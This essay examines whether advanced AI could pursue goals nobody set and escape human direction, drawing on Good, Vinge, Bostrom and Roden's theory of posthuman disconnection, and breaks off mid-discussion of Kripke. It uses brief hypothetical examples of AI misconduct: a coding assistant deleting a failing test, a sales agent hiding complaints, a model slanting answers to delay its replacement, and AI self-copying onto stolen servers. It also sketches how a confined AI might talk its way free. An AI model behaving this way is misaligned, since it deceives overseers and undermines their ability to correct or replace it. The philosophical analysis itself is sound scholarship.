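# Advanced AI with an agenda of its own and the debate about a posthuman future

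## The claim and the terms it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems may one day pursue goals that no person gave them or would approve. If people could no longer correct such systems, and the systems could keep themselves running without people, civilisation might continue on a path that humans neither choose nor steer. Some writers who expect this future fear it and others welcome it, while critics doubt one part or another of the reasoning.

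The debate draws on two bodies of work. Philosophers of the posthuman ask what it would take for something descended from humans through technology to no longer be human. Theorists of artificial agents ask what goals a machine could have and what it would do to reach them. Both groups use the words "autonomy", "goal" and "control", but not always with the same meanings, and some of their disagreements depend on what these words mean.

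### The terms

An agent is a system that chooses its actions for what they are likely to bring about. A program that takes a request for a cheap flight, compares prices and tries another airline when the first site fails is an agent in this sense, and a pocket calculator is not. The definition does not require feelings. The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, met the objection that machines cannot have motives, since they feel neither pleasure nor pain, by pointing to homing missiles, which behave as if they had motives. (He added that perhaps machines could feel after all.)

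A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that it averts trouble that would get in the way of things people do want. An AI's final goal could be as odd as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Intelligence in this sense determines how well an agent pursues a goal but not which goal it pursues. Bostrom calls this independence the orthogonality thesis.

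Operational autonomy is the ability to choose the means to a given goal without human help. A delivery robot that finds its own way round a closed road has it, even though someone else chose the destination. People who call an AI "autonomous" often mean only this. An AI has an agenda of its own if its conduct is guided over time by a set of goals that no human set and no human would endorse. A criminal's hacking program doesn't meet this definition, because a human set its goal, even though most people would abhor it. Nor does a translation program that starts flagging doubtful passages without being told to, because its users would welcome that. An agenda of its own doesn't have to include a new final goal. A sales agent whose task is to raise revenue might hide complaints from its managers for months, and this would count even if it hid them purely as a means to raising revenue.

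Alignment is the match between the goals a system pursues and the goals its developers or users intend it to pursue. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug and it instead deletes the test that exposes the bug, the assistant is misaligned with the programmer. Human direction is the ability of humans to set, correct and revoke the goals that AI systems pursue. A bank has direction over its trading program as long as its staff can change the program's targets or shut it down. A system can have one of these properties without the other. A misaligned program remains under human direction while people can still notice and fix the fault. A perfectly aligned program would no longer be under human direction if its owners lost the power to change its instructions, even if it continued to serve them well.

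Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level. A machine that could out-think every laboratory, firm and government in their own fields would qualify. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests that a superintelligent system would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Speed alone may not make a machine superintelligent. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) calls a human-equivalent mind that simply runs faster only "weakly" superhuman, and wonders whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at any speed, would produce one human insight.

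### From Butler to Vinge

The idea that machines might succeed humanity is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler asked what sort of creature would follow man as master of the earth. He answered that people were building it themselves. He compared the development of machines to natural selection in animals, with usefulness to people deciding which machines are kept and refined. By choosing and improving machines in this way, people daily add to their "self-regulating, self-acting power". Butler predicted that man would eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live quite comfortably.

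Butler's machines have no ill will, ambition or wants, and they depend on people to feed, repair and build them. If humanity died out, he wrote, the machines would fare as badly as humans would if every other animal in Britain died, or worse. He expected this dependence to weaken only if machines acquired reproductive organs of their own, and thought people might well supply them because doing so served human interests. Meanwhile, more people each day spent their lives tending machinery. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people can no longer do this, their servitude has already begun. Much of the letter is a joke, including a passage on the courtship of steam engines, but it tells a complete story in which machines gain supremacy over humans without seeking it.

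In 1951 Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought that even then the human species should feel greatly humbled. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes the passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019).

Good's 1962 essay replaced Butler's slow breeding of machines with deliberate design. Engineers would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, work up at great expense to that of a human baby, and then, for a little more money, to that of a baby Newton. They would then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead.

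Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can. Since humans designed this one, it could design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good calls the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

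Good attached a condition to that last sentence, which Vinge quotes in full, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Only this condition addresses human control, and the reasoning about design doesn't support it, because a machine's skill at designing machines is no evidence of its docility. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

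The explosion also depends on how people create human-level intelligence. Chalmers says the method must be "extendible", meaning that people or machines can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the act of conception does not make children more intelligent. Copying a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, would not obviously be extendible either, since past a certain point a better copy is only more faithful to the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and let it run longer.

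Extendibility gets the process started, but whether it keeps going or levels off depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence multiplies a hundredfold after 49 generations, which Chalmers mentions as a possible threshold for superintelligence. If returns diminish instead, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many generations follow. Good's definition is compatible with both cases.

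Chalmers cautions that an intelligence explosion may not extend to the abilities people care about, such as doing science or taking over the world. An ability will explode only if it rises together with the self-reinforcing skill that drives the explosion, and this condition matters for any conclusion about control. He finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. He also adds "absent defeaters" to each step of his version of the argument, to allow for disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. The idea has a poor record on timing. Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

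In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead placed the turning point at the day when machines could handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Butler's machines lacked this ability. Human culture, which had always depended on human bodies to carry it, could then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human genes would have lost to a new kind of competitor. Moravec expects machines to take over because they carry culture on faster than people can, and his argument, like Butler's, does not depend on their being malicious.

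Moravec (1989) estimated when the change would come by comparing brains with computers in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book. He estimated that the retina does the work of about a billion computer instructions a second and that the whole brain does some 10,000 times as much. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. Chalmers, writing two decades later, thought hardware was a poor guide because finding the right algorithms was the harder problem. Even a sound estimate of processing power would not settle what goals the resulting machines would have.

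Vinge brought these strands together in 1993 and called the outcome the Post-Human era. He lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He reasons that progress would speed up once such minds drive it. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can in the world, and faster minds would gain a similar advantage over humans. They would also make still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. The philosopher David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, points out that this reasoning doesn't depend on the form of the technology, as long as it is extendible.

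Up to this point, Vinge repeats Good's argument and adds more routes to superhuman intelligence. His own contribution is to argue that humans could neither stop the process nor control it. A ban would fail, he argues, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so whoever forbids the work ensures that someone else gets there first. Physical confinement would also fail, in his view. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers experiences a year in about half a minute of their time, and over some years of its own time it could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. He thinks building rules into the machine would work no better, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

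The story of the fast prisoner assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, but a machine would not want that just because it was fast. The argument about competition is stronger because it would hold even for machines that wanted nothing. But it shows only that restraint puts people at a disadvantage, while Vinge concludes that restraint cannot happen. He does allow that people have some freedom over the initial conditions, and compares this to the way small things can set off an avalanche. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

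### The argument in five steps

None of these authors sets out the whole of the argument now in dispute. The following version is a reconstruction that separates claims that are usually made together.

1. Some AI systems will be agents that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Some of those goals will be ones that no human set or would endorse.
3. Humans will lose the ability to correct those goals.
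4. The systems will be able to maintain and reproduce themselves without humans.
5. Humans will then have little or no part in what follows.

None of the five steps mentions superintelligence. An intelligence explosion would make the loss of correction (step 3) more likely and more sudden, because it is hard to correct a system that anticipates every correction. But a very large population of machines, each no cleverer than a good engineer, could in principle satisfy all the steps. So someone who thinks that returns to intelligence diminish quickly has answered Good and Vinge but still has to answer this argument.

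The older texts help least with step 2, unwanted goals. Butler's machines have no wants, and Moravec relies on competition between kinds of culture. Good considers a selfish machine that might refuse to design its successor, but he thinks engineering can solve that problem. Vinge, in his comparison with rabbits, infers a difference in purposes from a great difference in intelligence. That inference fails on Bostrom's account, in which intelligence and final goals vary independently, so that a superintelligent machine could in principle serve human goals as faithfully as any others. By the same reasoning, however, a machine's intelligence would not guarantee that its goals were decent.

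Butler's letter shows why self-maintenance (step 4) should be a separate step, since people can stop giving the orders well before machines can do without them. As long as machines need people to run the mines and power stations, people keep some influence over events because they can bargain or stop work.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the first four premises. A colony of self-repairing machines could pursue some pointless goal in a remote desert, beyond anyone's power to correct, while people went on governing themselves everywhere else. All four premises would then be true and the conclusion false. The argument also needs the premise that the systems come to control so much that their conduct determines what happens to everybody else.

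Whether the outcome would be good, bad or beyond human judgment is a separate question from whether the five steps are sound. Someone can accept the steps and welcome the result, or find them far-fetched and still regard the result as the worst thing that could happen. Butler wrote that people would probably be better off under the machines than in their present wild state, but he then recommended war against the machines. Vinge thought that physical extinction was one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. Roden describes the posthuman prospect as the possibility that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. He denies that this implies any improvement, and adds that if posthumans differed from humans as much as humans differ from other primates, humans might be unable to assess posthuman lives fairly.

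### Five scenarios

Writers who predict an end to human direction often mean different events. In a takeover, a single agent gains control against human wishes. In what recent authors call gradual disempowerment, people slowly hand over decisions and tasks until they can no longer take them back, though firms or governments may have set every goal along the way. In a deliberate handover, people decide that AI successors should take their place. In a departure, AI systems leave human society and carry on by themselves, perhaps in space, while people stay in charge of what remains.

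In a merger, people become part of whatever replaces them. Vinge thought this was probably a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. One project he proposed was chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. Moravec wanted a merger because he disliked the thought of spending a long life listening to machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. He doubted that genetic engineering would be enough, since brains would still be made of protein, with neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second. Chalmers similarly suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage, and that systems without one would overtake it. If he is right, a merger that keeps the biological core may only delay replacement, and people who hope to keep their place by merging would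 have to give up that core too.

| Scenario | Agents with lasting goals (1) | Goals no human set or would endorse (2) | Humans cannot correct the goals (3) | Systems maintain and reproduce themselves (4) | Humans have little or no part (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one agent | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed only if the agent is to do without human labour | Yes, once the agent can do without human labour |
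| Slow transfer of decisions | Not needed; simpler tools can be enough | Not needed | Needed; it comes about through dependence | Not needed; people may go on tending the machines | Little part in decisions, perhaps a large part in the work |
| Deliberate handover | Needed | Not needed; people endorse the goals | Needed; people give up the ability by choice | Needed if the handover is to be complete | Yes, by choice |
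| Departure | Needed | Needed, unless people send the systems away | Needed, for the systems that leave | Needed | No; people keep what the systems leave behind |
| Merger | No separate AI agent needed | Not needed | Not needed for those who merge; others may lose the ability | Not needed while biological humans remain part of the system | Depends on whether the merged beings count as human |

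## What makes a being posthuman

Writers about the future use "posthuman" in at least four senses, and whether people who had merged with machines would still count as human depends on which is meant. Bostrom applies the word to beings with far greater capacities than anyone has now. The philosopher Nicholas Agar applies it to a population that no longer interbreeds with ordinary humans. A school of cultural critics applies it to people alive today. Roden applies it to anything that began inside human civilisation and, after some technical change, can live and act outside it. Roden's sense is the most directly relevant to AI, and he arrived at it partly by criticising Bostrom and Agar.

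### Greater capacities and separate breeding

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition (memory, reasoning and attention, but also the ability to appreciate music or a joke) and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people). A woman who was still fit and working at 170 would therefore be posthuman even if she had an ordinary memory. Bostrom has some sympathy with the view that the word "posthuman" causes more confusion than clarity.

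His definition doesn't depend on where a being comes from or who controls it. A creature from another planet that naturally lived for a thousand years in good health would be posthuman. An AI that reasoned far better than any person would also be posthuman, even if it obeyed every instruction.

Roden objects that Bostrom's definition builds in a value judgment, because it defines the posthuman as having more of what people already value. He imagines descendants who think together in a rich but non-linguistic way and gradually stop using language. They might lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white, and gain an ability for which nobody now has a concept. It is not clear that this would be an enhancement. His other example is the Borg, a collective in the television series *Star Trek* that gets its great powers from linking drones whose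 personalities are suppressed. The Borg are the weaker example, because the collective reasons far better than any human and would meet Bostrom's definition if it counts as a single being. The descendants without language are a harder case for Bostrom. He says that capacities besides his three may be fundamental, so he could add to the list, but only capacities that someone can already name.

Agar opposes radical enhancement, which he defines in *Thoughts about our species' future* (Agar, 2010) as raising people's attributes and abilities far beyond what humans can currently reach. This is close to Bostrom's threshold, but Agar defines the human species differently. According to *Book review: Nicholas Agar's Humanity's End* (Bronstein, 2010), Agar takes a species to be a set whose members are normally able and willing to reproduce with one another. On this view, posthumans would arise only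 where enhancement created a reproductive barrier between the enhanced and everybody else. If people like the baker kept marrying and having children with unenhanced neighbours, Agar's definition would still count them as human, although Bostrom's would count them as posthuman.

Bronstein replies that the idea of a species may become obsolete if most reproduction takes place in a petri dish. Roden adds that routine gene transfer between species would make natural barriers less important, and that the idea does not apply to things that do not reproduce sexually. The last point is decisive for AI, because no program has ever been able to have children with a human, so this barrier cannot mark a later change. Bronstein suggests defining a species instead as a group engaged in a common act of "social reproduction", which seems to mean passing on a shared culture. The test would then be whether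 a being takes part in human society, whatever its body is like. Roden's definition also works this way.

### The posthuman as a description of the present

Critical posthumanists use the word differently, to criticize humanism. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) defines humanism as any view that privileges humans over other forms of life, usually because of some special faculty such as reason. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, the cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter distinguishes "posthumanism" about a being that comes after the human from "posthumanism" as thinking that comes after humanism. Critical posthumanists mean the second. They question the habit of treating humans as radically different from animals and technological objects, but do not predict that anything will replace people.

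Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) celebrated crossing the boundaries between human and machine and between nature and culture. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), N. Katherine Hayles argued that one conception of the human was ending, that of a self-governing individual who exercises free choice. It had fitted, at best, people with enough wealth and power to think of themselves that way. Rosi Braidotti (2019) calls the posthuman a "historical condition" and asks how the humanities should work within it. In Herbrechter's reading of Braidotti, people whom humanism never counted as fully human may already be posthuman, without any technology.

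These critics often dislike the futures that enhancement enthusiasts hope for. Roden (2018) reports in *Humanizmus, transzhumanizmus és poszthumanizmus* that Hayles and Neil Badmington regard the plan to copy minds into computers as "hyperhumanism", because it revives Descartes's picture of a self independent of matter. Herbrechter comes closest to the dispute about AI in his suspicion that the leaders of a few giant technology companies believe the planet, like a car, would be safer without a human driver.

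Critical posthumanism contributes the premise that people have always depended on tools, animals and institutions. If that is true, "humans" and "machines" are not two separate groups that might one day split, and anyone who says a machine could break away has to explain what it would be breaking away from. Critical posthumanism makes no claim about whether AI systems will escape human control, and evidence about AI could not refute it.

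### The Wide Human

Roden uses the concept of the Wide Human to explain what makes a being posthuman. He needs it to make clear what he means by speculative posthumanism, his claim that technical change could give humans descendants who are no longer human. He considers this claim more plausible than Vinge's because it does not require an intelligence explosion. Natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including humans, and he sees no reason to think that new forms will stop appearing now.

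A narrow human is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The Wide Human is the system of people, tools, domesticated animals, languages, laws and cities that depend on one another. Under Roden's rule, something is a wide human as long as it both depends on the Wide Human to keep functioning and contributes to the system's operations to some degree. People are both narrow and wide humans, while mobile phones are only wide humans.

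He supports this with examples of dependence in both directions. The people who invented dairy farming, around 10,000 BC, unintentionally altered their descendants' bodies by creating surroundings that favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposes that language had a similar effect, because once early humans used symbols, those whose brains handled symbols well had an advantage. People today can calculate with very large numbers only because they have learned numerals and routines such as long division. Aircraft-carrier groups and financial markets, in turn, need people much as an animal needs its vital organs.

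The rule is circular as a definition because it explains membership of the Wide Human by dependence on the Wide Human. Mutual dependence alone does not identify the system Roden means, since bees and flowering plants also depend on and contribute to one another. He identifies it as the planet-wide network that includes biological humans. This makes the idea usable, but the wide human is still defined by reference to the narrow one. Roden later suspected that the Wide Human might be only another way of asserting human privilege.

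Roden calls the Wide Human an "assemblage", a term he takes from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda. An assemblage has powers that none of its parts has alone, but any part, even one the whole needs, could in principle detach and exist separately. A city, for example, has powers that no citizen has, but its citizens can move away. If parts could not detach, nothing could leave the Wide Human, and disconnection, his term for such a departure, would be impossible by definition.

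### Descent and departure

A posthuman must also descend from humans in some sense, or Bostrom's long-lived alien would qualify. Roden defines a wide human descendant as the result of a technically mediated process whose cause is either

- (A) a part of the Wide Human, which may be biological, technological or a mixture; or
- (B) another wide human descendant.

Clause A covers the first generation and clause B all later ones. Suppose that engineers build a machine, M1, that M1 designs and builds M2, and that M2 builds M3 after all the engineers have died. M1 descends from humans under clause A, and M3 does so under clause B, even though no human helped build it. M3 need not resemble a human.

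Descent does not make anything posthuman, since a new phone is a wide human descendant too. According to Roden, a wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if

- (I) it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration; or
- (II) it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Condition II makes posthumanity hereditary, which has an odd result. Suppose that M3 has left the Wide Human and builds a machine, M4, that returns to Earth, works in a factory and relies on it for power and spare parts. M4 is posthuman because it descends from M3, but it is also a wide human because it belongs to the Wide Human. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) instead defines a posthuman as something that originated in the Wide Human, or whose ancestors did, and that "now acts outside of it". M4 does not act outside it, so it isn't posthuman under this later definition. The later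 definition also fits better when engineers build a machine to be self-sufficient from the start, because such a machine could hardly cease to belong to a system it never joined.

Neither version mentions human nature. Many people would expect a definition of the posthuman to start from a human essence, a set of properties that no human can lack. If the capacity for moral deliberation were part of that essence, a descendant who lost it would no longer be human. Roden grants that this approach is simple and would be convenient, because people could judge each posthuman future by asking what its inhabitants had lost.

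Roden's main objection to essentialism is that scientists do not need essences to explain how living things, societies and tools came about. Natural selection works on differences between individuals and does not impose a shared form on them. Like DeLanda, Roden treats a species as one large, scattered individual with a history, and he treats the Wide Human the same way. Leaving the Wide Human is therefore more like seceding from a country than losing an essential property. In 2018 he added that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is.

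The argument from science works well against a biological essence. It is weaker against someone who uses "human" as a moral category defined by reason or conscience, since that person was not trying to explain how species arise. Roden can leave that dispute open because his definition is compatible with a human essence but doesn't rely on one. A review of his book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews endorses this position, arguing that critics who say posthumans are impossible without a human essence wrongly assume that only differences in essential properties matter.

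Under this definition, whether a thing is posthuman depends on its relation to its surroundings, so its internal make-up does not settle the question. Two copies of the same program could differ in status if one runs in a rented data centre and engineers have given the other factories that make everything it needs. Disconnection can also be gradual. The descendants who think without language might drift out of human society over many generations, while a few keep enough language to talk to people.

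### Why a discarded phone is not posthuman

Roden stipulates that only agents can disconnect from the Wide Human. Otherwise, a phone in a landfill would count as posthuman, because it no longer contributes anything to the Wide Human and so, by the membership rule, has left it. Like ruins and wrecked ships, the phone has lost its human use but does not act on its own.

The stipulation needs an account of agency that does not exclude strange agents in advance. Daryl Wennemann, who follows Kant, holds that a true agent must be a person, someone who can respond to reasons and belong to a moral community. If he is right, posthuman agents will be social creatures much like humans, however odd their bodies. Roden thinks this assumes too much. For him, an agent need only be a system that maintains itself. He measures its agency by its functional autonomy, which is its capacity to use the world to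 survive while becoming useful in turn to other things. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy by limiting movement, and learning a skill or getting fitter increases it.

A system can have functional autonomy without beliefs, language or a concept of itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has some functional autonomy. A program that books flights is an agent in the ordinary sense but has very little functional autonomy, because it does nothing to keep its own computer running. It does have operational autonomy, and a system can have a lot of that even if people supply all its electricity, parts and repairs.

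Functional autonomy comes in degrees, so the line between agents and mere objects is vague. A solar-powered weather station that its owners have forgotten does a little to keep itself going, because it recharges its battery every morning. Roden sets no minimum degree of autonomy, but he also holds that posthumans go "feral", meaning that they acquire the capacity to function and replicate outside the human network. This excludes the station, which cannot make another station and whose battery will eventually fail. Roden later doubted whether even self-maintenance is a safe requirement, since a "hyperplastic" agent, one that could redesign itself without limit, might have no stable self to maintain.

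A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Roden says too little about the difference between agents and moral agents. A being that can keep itself alive need not care about right and wrong. The definition still stands, because disconnection requires only agency, not moral agency. But a posthuman's independence is then no evidence that it could take part in moral life.

### Four cases

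A toothbrush is one of Roden's examples of a wide human. It needs people to make it and give it a use, and it contributes to their health. If its owner throws it away, it leaves the Wide Human but does not become posthuman, because it is not an agent.

A pet pig, another of his examples, is a harder case because a pig is an agent. It belongs while it lives with its owners. If it escapes into a forest, survives and has young with wild boar, it has literally gone feral. It still isn't posthuman, because condition I requires that the departure happen "as a result of technical alteration", and no such alteration caused the pig's escape. Without that requirement, a stray cat that learned to hunt would also count as posthuman. If a laboratory had redesigned the pig so that it could live where no domestic pig had lived before, the escaped pig would qualify.

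An AI that runs its own power plants and still serves customers would depend on people for chips, fuel and repairs. Suppose it supplies all of these itself and prepares tax returns for a million households. It contributes to the Wide Human but no longer depends on it. The membership rule requires both, so the AI has ceased to belong, and because a technical change brought this about, it is posthuman. The change is important because its customers can no longer influence the AI by threatening to withhold anything it needs, though they might still find it absurd to call it posthuman.

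The last case is an AI that runs on stolen computing time, copies itself between companies' servers and does no work for anyone. It depends completely on the Wide Human but contributes nothing to it, so by Roden's membership rule it does not belong. If a technical alteration brought it to this state, condition I makes it posthuman. Yet it is not feral in Roden's sense, because it could not function or replicate outside the human network. His membership rule and his description of feral entities therefore give opposite answers.

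Most of what Roden writes favours the independence requirement. He explains that current AI systems have not disconnected because people build and maintain them and human artefacts power them. He does not mention what these systems contribute. But the summary that opens his 2018 paper counts against it. There he writes that a robot is a wide human as long as it depends on its human-related functions to exist. The AI on stolen servers has no such functions.

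The definition could keep the membership rule and add to condition I that the being must be able to function and replicate outside the Wide Human. The AI on stolen servers would then be a parasite, like a sewer rat, and neither a wide human nor a posthuman. The AI with its own power plants would still be posthuman if it could also copy itself, because it could go on without people. Dropping contribution from the membership rule would be a worse fix. The AI on stolen servers would remain a wide human, but so would every sewer rat, which is not what Roden meant by a system of mutual dependence.

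### Independent existence and independent purposes

The repaired definition specifies what a being needs in order to exist, but not what it is trying to do. Roden's texts are less clear on this point because he uses the name "disconnection thesis" for several claims. In an early abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he used it for the possibility that humans could not understand posthuman lives or compare their value with that of human lives. In 2013 he used it for the two conditions for being posthuman. In 2018 he used it for the claim that posthumans could acquire "purposes not set by humans" through a technological change in their powers. A few lines later he wrote that a posthuman acts outside the Wide Human, as though this were a stricter statement of the same idea.

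A machine can have purposes of its own without being able to live on its own, and vice versa. In the table, "independent purposes" means purposes that make up the machine's own agenda. This is a little narrower than Roden's phrase because it leaves out goals that nobody set but people would endorse.

| | Goals that humans set or would endorse | Goals that no human set or would endorse |
|---|---|---|
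| **Needs humans or their infrastructure** | An ordinary translation service | A model in a data centre with an agenda of its own |
| **Can keep going and replicate without humans** | A self-copying probe that carries out a human order | A self-sufficient colony of machines with an agenda of its own |

Suppose astronomers send the probe to map the asteroid belt. It mines metal, makes solar panels and builds copies of itself to continue the mapping. It needs nothing from Earth and has more functional autonomy than any human, since humans can't survive in the asteroid belt without equipment. It is posthuman by Roden's test of acting outside the Wide Human, but not by his test of purposes, because it does only what the astronomers told it to do.

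The model in the data centre is the opposite case. It answers customers' questions and, wherever it can, slants the answers so that its owners will delay replacing it. Nobody gave the model this aim, and nobody would approve of it. But the model would stop running without technicians, a building or constant electricity. It has an agenda of its own, but it is still a wide human because it also does useful work.

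People might call either machine "beyond human direction", probably meaning that the probe doesn't need anyone or that the model has a goal nobody chose. Neither is the same as the loss of human direction, since people may still be able to change the machine's goals. If the probe still receives radio messages and accepts new orders, the astronomers direct it even though it could survive without them. If its receiver breaks, they can no longer revoke their order, although the probe still has the aim they gave it. The model remains under direction as long as its owners can discover the slanted answers and retrain it. If it hides them well enough, the owners lose that ability in practice, even though they still control the power supply.

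In the five-step argument, a robot factory that could repair and copy itself would be good evidence for step 4 (self-maintenance) but none for step 2 (unwanted goals). A model that deceived its owners would be evidence for step 2, but not that machines could run mines. The remedies differ too. The model's owners can inspect it, retrain it or turn it off. The astronomers cannot cut off the probe's power, so they depend on a working receiver and on having given the probe a good order in the first place.

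A system could also move from one cell of the table to another. The probe might acquire new purposes that nobody gave it and that it didn't choose. Copying is rarely perfect, and if some copies spent a little more time building further copies and a little less time mapping, they would come to outnumber the rest. After enough generations, the asteroid belt might be full of machines that no longer mapped anything. Careful error-checking could slow this down or prevent it. Moving to the bottom row would be harder for the model in the data centre, because it would need mines, chip factories and power stations, and wouldn't get them just by having an agenda of its own.

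## Whether humans could understand or judge posthuman agents

People can correct a machine's goals only if they can find out what those goals are. This would be easy for the probe in the asteroid belt, because the astronomers wrote its orders. It would be much harder for a machine that had nothing people would recognise as a belief or a wish. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent could be that strange.

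According to what Roden calls bounded posthumanism, any real agent must be able to give reasons for what it does and follow norms it shares with others, so people could in principle understand it. Roden defends the opposite view, unbounded posthumanism. He holds that nobody can know in advance what every agent must be like, and that people could learn about posthumans only by making them or becoming them.

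### The case for limits

Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, sets out bounded posthumanism as an argument:

1. Every agent meets certain conditions.
2. An agent that is aware of being one can work out, correctly, that every other agent meets them too.
3. Humans are aware of being agents.
4. So humans can work out that every agent meets the conditions.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.

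The argument concludes that humans can work out that posthumans would meet the conditions too. Premises 1 and 5 already imply that they would. The rest of the argument is meant to show that humans can know this, and most of Roden's objections are to that claim. If he is right, posthumans might still turn out to be much like people, but nobody could count on it.

Wennemann requires an agent to be a person who can answer to reasons. The philosopher Donald Davidson argues for something similar. In his view, to believe that there is a cat behind the wall is to hold it true that there is one. Anyone who holds something true must understand that it could be false, and so must understand what a belief is. Davidson thinks this requires the ability to ascribe true and false beliefs to others, for which people need a common language. A dog seems to know that its master is home. If its master is also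 the president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thinks we have no real idea how to settle the question for a creature that can't speak.

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, treats reasoning as a social game. A parrot can learn to say "red" whenever it sees something red, but a person who calls a thing red is also committed to saying that it is coloured, and other people can ask what entitles her to the claim. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, and Brandom holds that only creatures that can do this have thoughts in the full sense. The parrot has thoughts only in the sense that people find it useful to describe it as having them.

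None of this restricts what posthumans could be made of. In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, Wolfendale (2018) treats language and technology as a partly independent system that has "formatted" our species for reasoning. He proposes to free reason from the human animal altogether, and expects this to happen eventually. The philosophers Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani have similar projects. Their future intelligences might have no human biology, but they would still be rational agents.

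One objection to the bounded view, which Roden mentions in passing, is that it denies agency to nearly all animals, including a wolf stalking a deer. Even if the view is correct, it implies only that people could understand posthumans in principle. A posthuman might have a good reason that took a million pages to state, and people could still have no idea what it was doing.

### Experience that its owner cannot describe

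Some philosophers look for the conditions of agency in their own experience. Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that people could grasp the flow of time by reflecting on it, and could learn from this how objects must appear in any world. If they were right, a posthuman that perceived objects at all would experience time much as people do.

Roden replies that some experience is "dark", meaning that having it gives people little or no understanding of it. Synthetic Zero's *Posthuman* (2016) offers the example of two musical pitches less than a semitone apart. A listener hears and reports the difference but can't remember it. In *Nature's Dark Domain*, Roden argues that the structure of time-awareness is also dark. The flow of time seems continuous, but to check this, people would have to examine it in finer and finer detail, which is beyond their attention and memory.

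If people can't tell what structure their own experience has, they can hardly tell that every other agent must share it. Premise 2, the claim that agents can infer what all agents are like, then fails for any condition on agency that comes from introspection. Roden (2014) concludes in *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena* that evidence could overturn such claims about cognition and agency even if they contain some insight.

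This is a reason for modesty, but not a reason to expect strange agents. It also does little to weaken Davidson's and Brandom's views, because they derive their conditions from language and social life.

### The interpreter nobody has explained

Roden argues that Brandom's theory depends on something it doesn't explain. Brandom accepts that creatures with language came from creatures without it, and that this change has a natural explanation. So he needs to explain how animals without concepts could begin to follow norms.

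He can't say that following a norm is just behaving in a regular way, for a reason he takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule that Kripke calls "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

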